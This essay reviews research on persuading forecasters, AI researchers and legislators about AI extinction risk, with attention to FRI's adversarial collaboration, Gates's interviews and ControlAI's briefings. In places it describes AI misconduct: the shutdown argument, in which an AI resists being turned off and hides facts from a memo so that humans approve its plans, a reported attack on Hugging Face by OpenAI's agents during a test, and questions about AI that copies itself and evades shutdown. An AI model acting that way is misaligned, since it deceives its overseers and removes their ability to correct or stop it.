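The estimates may also depend on how the question is asked. The tournament's organisers also surveyed members of the public, who gave far lower estimates of extinction risk when asked for odds, such as "1 in 1,000", than when asked for percentages. A commenter put the difference at a factor of a million. An FRI employee replied that experts and superforecasters were probably less affected, since most experts had already considered the question and superforecasters are used to thinking about probabilities. That seems right, but even an effect a thousandth as large would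 change the estimates more than the participants' discussions did.

### Eight weeks with the other side

In April and May 2023, FRI tried to create better conditions for discussion by running an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. Eleven "sceptics", nine of them superforecasters, had each put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in the tournament. Eleven "concerned" participants worked on AI safety or knew a lot about AI, and FRI expected each to put the chance of an existential catastrophe above 10%.

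The project lasted eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on it, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Sceptics read introductory material on AI risk and questioned outside experts. Every two weeks each participant had a video call with someone from the other group, usually with a moderator, and the two were asked to summarise each other's views. Moderators stepped in the few times an exchange on an online forum became combative.

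| Estimated chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics, median | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Sceptics, mean | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Concerned, median | 25% | 20% |
| Concerned, mean | 28.4% | 23.8% |

The concerned group came down by about five points. The sceptics barely moved, and the direction is unclear because their median rose while their mean fell.

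Most of the concerned group's shift had little to do with the sceptics' arguments. Six people lowered their estimates, and three of them said the reason was how policymakers or the public had responded to AI. GPT-4 had just come out, and one participant went from 60% to 30% partly because public awareness had shifted and most of the field's leading figures had signed a warning. Another had moved some probability from existential catastrophe to an AI "takeover", which the project counted as a catastrophe only if humanity also died out or collapsed almost completely and permanently. This participant may have been just as worried as before, even though their estimate fell.

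Without a comparison group, FRI couldn't separate the effect of the discussion from that of the news. The project is still good evidence that misunderstanding was not the main cause of the dispute. In a final survey, the sceptics and the concerned group each listed the best arguments on both sides, and each group's account of the other's case closely matched the other's own. Some participants still complained that the other side had misunderstood them, and a deeper kind of understanding may take longer than eight weeks.

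We should be more careful about concluding that discussion can't change people's minds. FRI chose the sceptics from people who still gave very low estimates in a tournament designed to persuade them, which excluded anyone the arguments had already convinced. The selection also favoured settled views in the concerned group, though less strongly, since many of its members had worked on AI risk for years. These 22 people were therefore hard to persuade, and campaigners seldom need to win over people like them.

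### Where the disagreement lay

The two groups' forecasts were closer on other questions. Both thought it very likely that by 2100 AI would outperform humans in over 95% of economically relevant fields (medians of 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the concerned group). When FRI asked about a wider set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including a halving of the population and very low human well-being, the sceptics' median was 30% and the concerned group's was 40%.

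The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median sceptic said 2450. Sceptics also thought that even a powerful AI would find it very hard to kill everyone, because some people would survive in remote places. But this can't explain most of the gap. When FRI asked for the chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, the median was still 1% among sceptics and 32% among concerned participants.

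The two groups reached these estimates by reasoning differently. The sceptics distrusted long theoretical arguments and started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the observation that the arrival of humans drove many less intelligent species extinct. Both starting points are reasonable, and neither group could show the other that its starting point was wrong.

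FRI also asked participants to look for cruxes, meaning questions that would be settled by 2030 and would change people's estimates. They proposed about 250 ideas. One of the best was whether METR or a similar evaluator would find that AI could copy itself, gather resources and avoid being shut down. If so, the sceptics would worry more, and if not, the concerned group would worry less. But participants' forecasts implied that knowing the answer would on average narrow the gap between a typical pair only from 22.7 points to 21.5.

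Arithmetic explains some of this apparent stubbornness, because people who are nearly certain can't consistently expect to change their minds by much. If a sceptic who puts the risk at 0.1% thought there was more than a 10% chance that new evidence would raise their estimate to 1%, the estimate should already be above 0.1%, because 10% of 1% is 0.1%.

Rosenberg and colleagues found that theory rarely moved the sceptics, but the sceptics said that real demonstrations of dangerous abilities would. The Hugging Face attack, which impressed Engagious's conservative listeners, is closer to such a demonstration than any thought experiment.

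Forecasters have changed their views since then, apparently because of events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports on a separate panel that rated how important AI would be by 2040, on a scale where credit cards are at 7, electricity is at 8 and agriculture is at 9. Between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and superforecasters' rose from 7.50 to 7.89, roughly halving the gap between them. The question was about AI's impact, good or bad, so the results don't show that superforecasters now worry more about extinction.

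Events so far also don't show which side was right. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, published in 2025, checked the tournament's first 38 results. In July 2025, AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, an outcome to which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Superforecasters thus underestimated AI progress more than experts did, but the two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions. Participants who did better on these questions were no more or less worried about extinction than the rest.

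Discussion did show the groups which disagreements mattered. The sceptics already expected very capable AI, but they wanted to know why it would end up killing people and why nobody would stop it in time. Without knowing this, someone might have tried to persuade them with charts of AI progress, which would have been largely wasted effort.

The groups may also have agreed more about policy than about probability. One sceptic wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk." Another saw no reason why the policy response to a 1% chance of losing most of humanity should differ from the response to a 25% chance. Instead of spending 80 hours trying to raise such a person's estimate, an advocate might do better to ask which policies they would already support. The estimate still matters for some policies, such as a costly global halt, which is much easier to justify at 25% than at 0.12%.

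One of the most informative questions for each group was whether its own peers would change their minds by 2030. FRI thinks the most likely reason is that people expect trusted colleagues to change their minds only when they have learned something important. If so, convincing one respected sceptic could shift opinion more than arguing with ten others, though it would probably be harder.

### Conversations on other subjects

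Researchers have tested conversation much more rigorously on other subjects. David Broockman and Joshua Kalla studied deep canvassing, in which a canvasser asks voters about their own experiences and listens without judging. In an experiment in Miami published in 2016, 501 voters who answered the door were randomly assigned to a conversation of about ten minutes about transgender people or one about recycling. The first group's feelings towards transgender people warmed by roughly 10 points on a 100-point scale, and the effect was still present three months later.

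Kalla and Broockman later tested which part of the conversation mattered. Their experiments, published in 2020, included 6,869 voters in seven places. Conversations about immigration that relied on arguments alone had no detectable effect. When canvassers and voters also exchanged personal stories, attitudes changed, and the change lasted at least four months. The effect was small, about enough to move an average person from the 50th percentile to the 53rd.

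Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand found nearly the opposite about arguments. In their 2024 study, 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory told a chatbot what they believed and why. The chatbot then spent about eight minutes answering the reasons some of them had given, and chatted with the others about something unrelated. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% in the first group and was still lower two months later. In a follow-up, the effect remained after most changes to the chatbot's approach but disappeared when the researchers told it not to use facts and evidence.

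The two sets of results may differ because people were asked to change different kinds of views. Conspiracy theories involve claims about past events, so a well-informed opponent can often show that a claim is false. Attitudes to immigrants or transgender people depend much less on any single fact. Views on AI risk have elements of both. A chatbot could correct someone who thinks that no serious scientist worries about extinction, but no fact settles whether an AI system much more capable than humans would turn against them. The sceptics in FRI's project made this complaint about theoretical arguments.

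Replying to a person's own reasons may be the most important thing these conversations had in common, though neither experiment tested it separately. This differs from adapting a message to someone's age or politics. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, giving the AI personal information about people added well under one point to its persuasiveness, far less than the difference between a conversation and a fixed message. A speaker in a large hall can't reply to each listener's reasons, although a question-and-answer session helps a little. Interviews with AI researchers and briefings of lawmakers allow much more individual reply.

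Deliberative polls try to do this for a whole population. Organisers invite a random sample, give everyone balanced briefing materials, and let them talk in moderated small groups and question experts. In 2019, *America in One Room* brought more than 500 US voters together for four days, with a control group of 844 who stayed at home. Opinions on the most polarised issues changed substantially. For example, the share of Republicans who wanted undocumented immigrants forced to leave before applying to return legally fell from 79% to 40%.

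Because there was a control group, we can be fairly confident that the event caused most of these changes, but not that the discussion did, since people also read the briefing materials and had time to think. Robert Goodin and Simon Niemeyer studied this in 2003 in a small Australian citizens' jury considering a road through a rainforest. The jurors changed their minds more while learning about the issue than during the discussion that followed. One small jury can't settle the question, but the result supports the suspicion that some of the shift at Harvard came just from thinking about AI for an hour.

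Deliberative polls on AI have mostly avoided the subject of human extinction. In October 2023, Meta and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab brought together 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States to discuss questions such as how human-like chatbots should be. The format would suit a question about superintelligence just as well if both sides approved the briefing materials. An advocacy group's assembly, such as the one Pull The Plug planned for its marchers, is a poor substitute because its participants are about as unrepresentative as Harvard's audience.

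Longer discussions did not reliably change people's views more. Voters in Miami changed their views about transgender people after ten minutes, while FRI's sceptics hardly changed theirs after 80 hours. Much of the difference is probably due to who took part, since the sceptics had spent months defending their views in writing, with their forecasts on record, and most of the voters had not.

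## AI researchers: interviews and surveys

AI researchers know more about how AI systems work than the voters in Miami did, but many of them, unlike the sceptics in FRI's project, have never argued with anyone about whether AI could escape human control. In February and March 2022, Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford, discussed that question with 97 AI researchers.

### Two arguments put to 97 researchers

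Gates found 92 of the 97 researchers among people who had submitted papers in 2021 to NeurIPS or ICML, two of the main machine-learning conferences, and the other five through recommendations. Most were academics, and 38 were PhD students. The invitation offered payment and asked about the benefits and risks of AI without mentioning AI safety, so people already worried about the subject had no special reason to accept. But Gates recalls that fewer than one in twenty replied, and thinks those who did were unusually friendly and sociable.

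In conversations of 40 to 60 minutes, Gates asked the researchers to imagine an AI that runs a company. Its owners tell it to maximise profit, but not to exploit people or run out of money. Gates then put two arguments to them. The goal argument is that nobody knows how to turn human values into a mathematical target, so highly intelligent systems will fail to optimise exactly what their designers intended, which is dangerous. The shutdown argument is that such a system would have a reason to stop people from turning it off, even if it had no wish to survive, because it can't make a profit while it is off. For example, if humans must read a one-page memo before approving its plans, it might leave out whatever would make them refuse.

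Of the 95 people who responded to the goal argument, 55 called it valid at some point. Of the 91 who responded to the shutdown argument, 55 called that one valid at some point. These counts overstate agreement, because the analysis counted anyone who ever said "valid" as agreeing. Of the 95 who responded to the goal argument, 58 called it invalid at some point, so at least 18 said both.

The most common objections to the goal argument were that developers would solve the problem as part of their normal work, that testing would catch failures before release, that nobody would design the objective so badly, and that AI doesn't need to be perfectly aligned. Some people pointed out that humans have alignment problems too. Against the shutdown argument, researchers mostly said that developers wouldn't build such an incentive into a system, or that humans or other AIs would supervise it. The first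 of these replies doesn't address the shutdown argument, which is that the incentive arises without anyone building it in. The objection about testing was reasonable in 2022 but looks weaker since July 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test.

Researchers at higher-ranked universities were more likely to accept both arguments (a correlation of about 0.37 among 67 people). But Gates examined many correlations, and some would look this strong by chance.

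### Whether the interviews changed minds

Gates asked some interviewees at the end of the interview whether they had changed their minds about anything. In late July, Gates emailed 86 of the 97 interviewees to ask whether the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs and whether it had led them to take any new action at work. Of those 86, 82 replied.

| Reported outcome | Yes | Share of those who answered | Share of all 97 |
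|---|---|---|---|
| Changed their mind during the interview | 24 of 58 | 41% | 25% |
| Lasting effect on beliefs | 42 of 82 | 51% | 43% |
| New action at work | 12 of 82 | 15% | 12% |

In the last column, everyone who didn't answer is counted as a no. This makes little difference for the two follow-up questions, but it matters much more for the first row, because Gates tended not to ask people who seemed very unlikely to have changed their mind, especially if they seemed frustrated. The true figure for that row is probably between 25% and 41%.

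Someone who came away more confident that the arguments were wrong could truthfully have reported a lasting effect, so the effect was not necessarily one an advocate would want. Among people who had called the goal argument valid, 45% reported a lasting effect, compared with about 60% of the rest. That gap could be due to chance, but we would expect the opposite if "lasting effect" meant "convinced".

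The study also had no comparison group. Between the interviews and the follow-up, OpenAI unveiled the image generator DALL-E 2, and a Google engineer publicly claimed that one of the company's chatbots was sentient. Some researchers would have changed their views about AI that spring without talking to Gates. Gates also both conducted the interviews and asked about their effect, which invites polite answers.

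The transcripts provide some evidence that doesn't depend on self-report. Thirty people said at some point that AI with broadly human abilities would never arrive, yet nine of them also estimated when it would. In all four of these cases that Gates's team checked, the estimate came later in the conversation. This suggests that a few people reconsidered as they talked, though people pressed for a date may offer one without much conviction.

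The answers about action are harder to interpret. During the interviews, 13 people expressed some interest in working on AI alignment, the problem of making AI pursue what its designers intend. None of them reported a new action in the follow-up, though only 11 answered it. All 12 people who did report one had either said they wouldn't work on alignment or not answered that question. Gates found this strange, but if each of the 11 had the same 15% chance of acting as everyone else, there would be about a one in six chance that none of them acted. Interested researchers mostly said they needed to know more, or wanted a specific problem close to their existing work. So persuading a researcher that the danger is real may not lead them to act unless the advocate can also offer such a problem.

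All of this happened before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. At the time, 41% of the interviewees had heard of AI alignment, and those who thought human-level AI would never come mostly said they couldn't see it emerging from current progress. Few researchers could say that as easily now. The same conversation might meet less resistance today, or have less effect because more people have already heard the arguments.

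### Arkose's calls

Between December 2023 and June 2025, staff at the non-profit Arkose held one-to-one calls with 311 machine-learning professionals. The calls lasted 37 minutes on average and covered catastrophic risks, research directions that suited the person's expertise, and jobs or funding. Of those who gave feedback, 78% said the call had accelerated their involvement in AI safety.

However, only 52% of them, about 162 people, gave feedback. About 126 reported an acceleration, or 41% of everyone Arkose spoke to. Some of the others may have benefited without filling in the form, but people who found a call useless have less reason to fill it in. Arkose also emailed conference-paper authors who seemed most likely to benefit, and 2.3% of the professionals it contacted responded.

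"Accelerated" is also a modest claim. Arkose considered it a great outcome to get a senior researcher involved one to three months sooner, which implies that many of these people would have become involved anyway. Six months after each call, Arkose asked what people had done. It reports "a variety of concrete actions" but has not published enough to show how many of them the call caused.

The calls were fairly cheap. Arkose sought $200,000 to help pay for another 300 to 800 of them, or roughly $250 to $670 each. It failed to raise the money and closed in 2025. Funders gave it little or no explanation, so we can infer almost nothing from its closure about whether the calls worked.

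Arkose could have tested the effect of its calls without spending much more, by randomly delaying some of them by six months and comparing what the two groups did in the meantime.

### What researchers like to read

An essay can reach thousands of researchers without an advocate having to talk to each one. For *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?* (2022), Gates and Burns asked 28 researchers who had written machine-learning papers to read or watch eight introductions to AI safety. The researchers rated each from 1 to 7 for how much they liked it, agreed with it and learned from it.

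The researchers preferred technical pieces written by machine-learning researchers for their peers. Their favourite was Jacob Steinhardt's series of posts, *More Is Different for AI*, about how AI systems can change qualitatively as they grow. They gave the lowest ratings to Joe Carlsmith's talk on existential risk from power-seeking AI, and the next lowest to Ajeya Cotra's essay on why alignment could be hard. Both are popular among people already worried about AI. In their comments, they asked for empirical evidence and objected to philosophical approaches, speculation and an emphasis on fear.

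The exact ranking means little. Steinhardt's piece averaged 5.7 for liking and Gates's own talk, which came second, averaged 5.4, a gap that chance could easily produce. Everyone read the pieces in the same order, so the early ones may have influenced reactions to the later ones. The researchers also knew who had written each piece. One commenter suggested repeating the study with the names swapped, because people may call an argument insightful if it comes from a respected colleague but speculative if it comes from a stranger. Gates agreed that status probably mattered.

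A more serious problem is that nobody asked the researchers whether a piece had changed their mind. Readers pointed out in the comments on *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?* that Steinhardt's posts barely mention alignment, and that an article unrelated to AI risk might have won. AI Impacts' decoy argument about music production shows that this worry is realistic. Gates's talk is more encouraging for advocates because it did well even though it was about alignment and existential risk throughout. It reported what other AI researchers had said in the interviews, which may have made the subject seem less like a complaint from outside the field.

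Other commenters objected to the study's aim. One argued that advocates should choose arguments because they are true, and discard any that would be just as persuasive if false. Alexander makes the same complaint about symmetric weapons. Another thought the real question was why knowledgeable people disagreed, and that the study was based on the assumption that the arguments were right and only needed better framing. One reply was that advocates and AI researchers may have different goals, and that a selfish person might rationally keep working on AI even if the risk were high.

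That reply explains why a researcher who accepts the argument might not act on it, but not why researchers find the argument speculative. Researchers who ask for evidence are criticizing the argument as well as expressing a preference. Advocates can learn from these ratings which introductions researchers are likely to finish, but they would have to answer the objections to learn whether the argument is sound.

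### Familiarity and concern

Researchers may be sceptical of AI risk because they don't know the arguments. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Field surveyed 111 people with professional experience or graduate training in machine learning, about 10% of those contacted. Two-thirds were academics and about a sixth worked in industry. Roughly ten were safety researchers, mostly from a fellowship programme that Field also took part in.

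Field drew nine common claims about AI from 42 of Gates's interviews and asked people how much they agreed with each. The answers formed two clusters. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to think that future systems would have no goals of their own, that we could always turn them off, and that others overstate catastrophic risks. People who saw it as an uncontrollable agent expected advanced systems to develop drives such as self-preservation, and thought researchers should worry about catastrophe.

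These clusters overlap. Overall, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that people overstate those risks. The two figures add up to 120%, so at least about a fifth of respondents agreed with both. Advocates can probably find common ground with these people by asking for research and precautions instead of insisting that disaster is likely.

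Many respondents did not know the basic vocabulary of AI safety. For example, 63% had either never heard of instrumental convergence, the tendency described in the shutdown argument, or knew only the name. Another 21% knew the term well or fairly well, a figure the abstract incorrectly gives as the share who had heard of it. Respondents who knew more were more concerned. Among those familiar with scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% thought we could always just turn AI off, compared with 41% of the others.

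Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity more than from disagreement. That may be right, but people who worry about AI also have a reason to read about it, so the causation could run the other way. The safety researchers in the sample knew the terms and were worried, and the sample was so small that even a few of them could create much of the pattern. Most of the links between familiarity and opinion are also weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that risks are overstated was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in that opinion. None of the ten self-described experts at the Harvard event raised their estimates of the risk.

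The survey also included a small randomised experiment on whether reading changes minds. Each person read one of four texts: a summary of the alignment problem by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, a vivid account of imminent superintelligence by Leopold Aschenbrenner, an older warning about technology in general by Bill Joy, or a news article that mentioned neither human-level AI nor extinction. Concern rose slightly after the readings, but Field found no significant effect. With only 87 people divided among the four texts, the experiment could have detected only a large effect. Readers rated Russell's text the most convincing, which fits the preference for fellow researchers that Gates and Burns found.

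### What researchers worry about

Two large surveys seem to conflict on how seriously AI researchers take extinction risk. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 4,260 researchers from June and July 2024. When asked what one thing worried them most about AI, only 3% named existential risk, fewer than named malicious use (11%), misinformation (9%), jobs (7%) or hype (5%). But in AI Impacts' 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, half put the chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment at 5% or more.

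Both results can be true, because a researcher who thinks there is a 5% chance of extinction may worry more about misuse that is already happening. O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers tend to see AI as a "normal technology", but that is too strong, since respondents were asked for only one worry. Another 4% named alignment and control, and some of them may have had extinction in mind. Still, researchers were clearly more optimistic than the public. Only 9% thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits, compared with 28% in a British public survey.

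The argument over these surveys also provides a little evidence about how researchers react to alarming language. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that AI Impacts invited Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, to take part. He declined after reading the questions, complaining that many of them took an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective".

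If many unconcerned researchers looked at the questions and never started, as Dietterich did, the results would exaggerate concern. AI Impacts' *FAQ* points out that 95% of people who answered at least one question reached the end. Even if all those who dropped out had been the least worried, the median would still have been 5%. This accounts for people who gave up partway, but not for those who never started. AI Impacts invited about 20,000 researchers, and roughly one in seven took part. O'Donovan and colleagues got usable answers from only about 4% of those they invited, and people who think AI risk is a distraction might have been especially keen to take part in a survey that let them say so.

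### Inside the AI companies

Most of these researchers work at universities, but advocates particularly want to influence the people building the most advanced systems. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies and four had previously done so. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

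That share would probably be lower in a random sample. The interviewers invited 182 people, found some by searching for papers on topics such as "intelligence explosion", and recruited ten through recommendations and professional contacts, including some from an AI safety training programme. The interviewees' accounts of their workplaces are more informative. All the company researchers reported regular internal discussions of recursive self-improvement, and one was impressed that leaders raised their worries openly and encouraged staff to think about them. One PhD student said that anyone who brought up such scenarios in universities risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

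If this is typical, advocates face different problems with the two groups. Academics may keep quiet about a worry that some of their colleagues share, so an open letter or a conference session could help by making it common knowledge. Company researchers already talk about the danger, so another briefing would tell them little.

The interviewees were less sure about remedies. They were divided on red lines, limits that should trigger a strong response from developers or governments if AI crosses them. Some thought that a line precise enough to enforce would no longer match the real danger. One company researcher called verification "a nightmare", and another thought that a threshold might look silly once AI had passed it without much happening. Almost all favoured transparency, such as mandatory reports on how far companies have automated their research. Someone calling for a halt would therefore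 need to show these people that it could work, and frightening them would not do that.

Field and colleagues also asked what evidence would change people's minds. Interviewees most often mentioned progress in coding, including the length of the tasks that AI can complete alone. Those who discussed this measure said the systems of the time could complete tasks of one to two hours, and looked ahead to tasks of 40 hours or more. By November 2026, METR estimated that the best public models could complete tasks of up to 27 hours, based on a new and harder set of tasks. Interviewees who meant what they said in 2025 should have changed their views somewhat since then, whether or not an advocate has spoken to them.

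### Public alarm and protests at work

None of these studies included questions about how researchers responded to public warnings such as the 2023 open letter, or to protests and hunger strikes outside their offices, so they can't show whether a protest makes employees more willing to challenge their company or more loyal to it. Both are plausible, since an employee with private doubts might be glad to see that others share them, while one who already works on safety might resent being treated as an enemy.

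The closest evidence is about written texts. Some of Gates and Burns's readers disliked an emphasis on fear, and one of Field's respondents dismissed a reading as "the usual dramatic narrativization of events". One researcher in the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues complained of people who see AI as evil "as if we lived in a sci-fi movie". These comments suggest that stark messages annoy some researchers, but they don't show how many, and annoyed researchers can still take a message seriously. A hunger strike might affect employees quite differently from an essay, because they have to walk past the striker.

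A useful study would anonymously survey employees at several AI companies every few months with the same questions, then compare changes at companies that faced a protest with changes at those that didn't. The comparison would be difficult because there are few such companies and protesters don't choose their targets at random. The study could at least record whether staff discussed the protesters' demands with their managers, signed anything, or left.

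## Legislators: field experiments and the record of briefings

Legislators are easier to study than the staff of AI companies because there are thousands of them and they leave a public record when they sponsor bills, sign statements or speak in debates. Researchers have also randomly assigned which legislators heard which message.

### Emails to 7,300 offices

In late 2021, Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, who study AI policy at Purdue University, worked with an AI think tank to email about 7,300 US state legislative offices, inviting legislators to a webinar on AI. Some emails told a story, such as the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams because of faulty facial recognition. Others offered expert information with a fact sheet, and a control email described the think tank and linked to its website. Each type had two framings, one about AI's ethical and social effects and one about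 economic and international competition. If the groups were equal, each of the six versions went to about 1,200 offices.

The outcome was engagement, which meant clicking a link or signing up for the webinar. Schiff and Schiff (2023), in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting*, report that expert information raised engagement by 28% over the control email and stories raised it by 34%. These are relative increases, so if 10 in every 100 offices had engaged with the control email, about 13 would have engaged with either of the others. The difference is too small to show that stories work better, and Schiff and Schiff treat the two as equally effective. The ethical and economic framings also did equally well, regardless of the legislator's party.

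Part of the gain may have come from the links, because a story about a wrongful arrest is more tempting to click on than a think tank's home page, even for someone with no interest in regulating AI. Some of the clicks may also have come from legislators' assistants rather than the legislators.

Legislators engaged more in states that had not yet passed laws on AI, and in legislatures with more staff and money. Schiff and Schiff see a dilemma in this, because the legislatures with the fewest resources probably need outside information most but are the hardest to reach.

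Advocates can conclude from this experiment that legislators don't need technical analysis before they will look at a new subject. It doesn't show how legislators react to talk of extinction, which wasn't one of the framings, or whether anyone who clicked later voted differently. It also took place a year before ChatGPT came out, when legislators probably received fewer emails about AI.

### Briefings on randomly chosen bills

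An experiment by the political scientist Adam Zelizer comes closer to measuring what legislators do. He described it to Grossmann (2022) in *Policymakers Follow Informed Expertise*. In 2015 Zelizer worked as an unpaid intern for a group of legislators interested in veterans' affairs in a Southern US state. He prepared briefings on 16 real bills and met about 75 legislators. Each heard about four of the bills, picked at random, in about 15 minutes of discussion.

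For every 20 legislators he talked to, about one cosponsored a bill who otherwise would not have.

He repeated the experiment in 2016 and also looked at legislators who shared an office with someone he had briefed. He estimated that the effect on office mates was about 60% as large as on the people he briefed. Briefing 100 legislators would therefore add about five cosponsors directly and three more among their office mates.

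Christian Fong, another political scientist, told Grossmann about similar evidence from the US Congress. Fong studied members who joined a committee mid-session, when no election had just changed other things too. Colleagues who had often cosponsored a new committee member's bills then voted with that member about four more times over the session. They already agreed on 73% of votes, so this was a noticeable share of the votes on which they had disagreed. If legislators copy colleagues who know a subject, an advocate who convinces one well-placed specialist may gain several votes.

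Zelizer warns against applying the 60% figure to other issues. The veterans' bills were popular and obscure, and legislators probably take fewer cues on contested issues they already know about. Superintelligence was also obscure when ControlAI began its briefings, but banning it would cost far more than any veterans' bill. Even in Zelizer's study, one bill with obvious appeal failed because the state would have had to pay for it. That bill would have stopped military training classes from using up a student's state scholarship.

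### ControlAI's method

ControlAI's British campaign provides a detailed record of what happens when advocates deliver a stark message in private meetings, though it did not assign anyone at random. The campaign moves lawmakers through five steps: cold outreach, a briefing, a request to sign a statement, a public comment, and action in Parliament.

Inviting only parliamentarians with a known interest in AI was slow, so ControlAI began writing to every parliamentarian. García Martínez followed up "relentlessly" with people who didn't answer and reports that nobody got angry and some said thank you. García Martínez ended each meeting by asking which other colleague might be interested.

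In the briefings, parliamentarians often raised objections that might never have come up in response to a written argument. One thought that a company's board would stop it from building anything too dangerous, because "that is what boards are for". A staffer said ChatGPT was only good for chicken recipes. Others were defeatist, pointing out that governments hadn't even managed to get videos of suicides off the internet. Unlike the writer of a leaflet, García Martínez could ask each person which of these they believed and then respond to it.

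ControlAI then asks lawmakers to sign a statement. It notes that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company chiefs have called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. It says that superintelligent systems would compromise national and global security, and that Britain should deliver on its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful AI. In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez recalls showing the statement to several MPs and staffers early on. They all predicted that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction".

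More than 100 parliamentarians signed the statement, which shows that the prediction was wrong even without a control group. Although the content is stark, the wording makes it easier to sign. A signatory endorses a sentence about what famous people have said, doesn't have to estimate the risk, and asks the government only to keep a promise it has already made.

Parliamentarians also wanted to know what they could do. One interrupted García Martínez halfway through an explanation to ask, saying, "I can go home very aware and still not know what to do." García Martínez now mentions possible next steps much earlier. This fits the theory that frightening messages work better when they include a remedy. Legislators have more remedies available than most people, such as asking a question in Parliament or tabling an amendment.

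When García Martínez took out newspaper articles about AI risk, parliamentarians usually asked to keep them. They also needed arguments simple enough to repeat, since a constituent or a journalist might ask why they had signed. Long research papers were of little use to them, because MPs typically have three to five staff, most of them busy with constituents' problems, and some peers have none.

García Martínez says the first ten supporters were the hardest to win because they had to go first. Numbers then rose steadily to 40 or 50, after which supporters introduced their colleagues and meetings became easier to get. We would expect this pattern if Zelizer's office mates are typical of legislators. ControlAI also explicitly aimed to make concern about superintelligence common knowledge in Parliament. García Martínez also credits events outside the campaign, including sexualised deepfakes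 and the visible speed of AI progress.

### What the conversion rate means

By 5 May 2026, ControlAI reported more than 160 meetings and 125 signatories, 93 at Westminster and 32 in the Scottish, Welsh or Northern Irish legislatures. In *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, lgonza and a co-author put the share of people who signed after a meeting at about 48.5%, excluding those who already supported the campaign.

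Those meetings can't account for all the signatures. If there were 160 meetings, 48.5% is about 78, so around 47 people apparently signed by email or before their meeting. ControlAI's British subscribers sent their MPs more than 10,000 emails, which the post estimates led to five to ten of these signatures, or one for every 1,000 to 2,000 emails. But emails cost ControlAI very little, and they may have made some MPs more willing to accept a meeting.

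ControlAI's rate of 48.5% isn't directly comparable to Zelizer's one in 20, because Zelizer counted only the cosponsors his briefings added, whereas ControlAI's rate includes people who would have signed anyway. If 30% of those who agreed to a meeting would have signed after just reading a letter, the meetings added 18.5 percentage points, which is still a lot but well under half of 48.5.

The rate also covers only lawmakers who agreed to meet. ControlAI wrote to lawmakers across the country, and after 16 months fewer than one in ten had signed.

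The signing rate has risen over time. About a third of the first 70 or so parliamentarians signed. Since 48.5% of all 160 have signed, about 60% of the later ones must have. ControlAI may have become better at explaining the problem, or lawmakers may have felt safer signing once colleagues had. Supporters may also have mostly introduced colleagues who already agreed with them.

Growth in signatures seems to have slowed. ControlAI had perhaps two dozen by mid-May 2025 and more than 100 by about the end of that year, a gain of some ten a month, but it didn't reach 125 until May 2026. *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026) gave the figure as "more than 125" at the end of July. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP who supports the campaign, still wrote of "over 125" in PoliticsHome after introducing a bill in September. By then ControlAI was asking lawmakers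 to support a ban, so signatures on the older statement no longer measure all of its progress. But the counts don't support García Martínez's description of a message that spreads "faster and faster".

ControlAI could test its meetings by randomly delaying some of them, as Arkose could have done with its calls. The results would be easy to check because the record of what lawmakers say in Parliament is public and searchable.

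### ControlAI and other campaigns

lgonza and the co-author compared ControlAI with eight other British campaigns. Three of these are the most useful for judging speed. The People's Pledge called for a referendum on membership of the European Union, Zero Hour wants a climate and nature law, and the Big Ask was a campaign by Friends of the Earth for the law that became the Climate Change Act.

We calculate a monthly rate by dividing the number of signatories by the length of the campaign in months. ControlAI's 125 signatories over 16 months come to about 7.8 a month. The table also gives this rate for MPs alone. The post says ControlAI's 93 signatories at Westminster were almost equally split between the two houses, so we count half of them as MPs. The last column divides the overall rate by the number of staff who worked on Parliament.

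| Campaign | Signatories | Months | Per month | MPs per month | Per month per parliamentary worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 125 | 16 | 7.8 | 2.9 | 2.6 |
| People's Pledge | 87 | 12 | 7.3 | 7.3 | 1.5–2.4 |
| Zero Hour | 246 | 66 | 3.7 | 2.9 | 1.9–3.7 |
| Big Ask | 412 | 42 | 9.8 | 9.8 | 0.5–1.0 |

ControlAI has the second-highest overall rate, but the People's Pledge and the Big Ask counted only MPs, who have voters and party managers to worry about. When only MPs are counted, ControlAI was no faster than Zero Hour and much slower than the other two. ControlAI did better per worker, although the staff numbers are rough and Zero Hour may have matched it.

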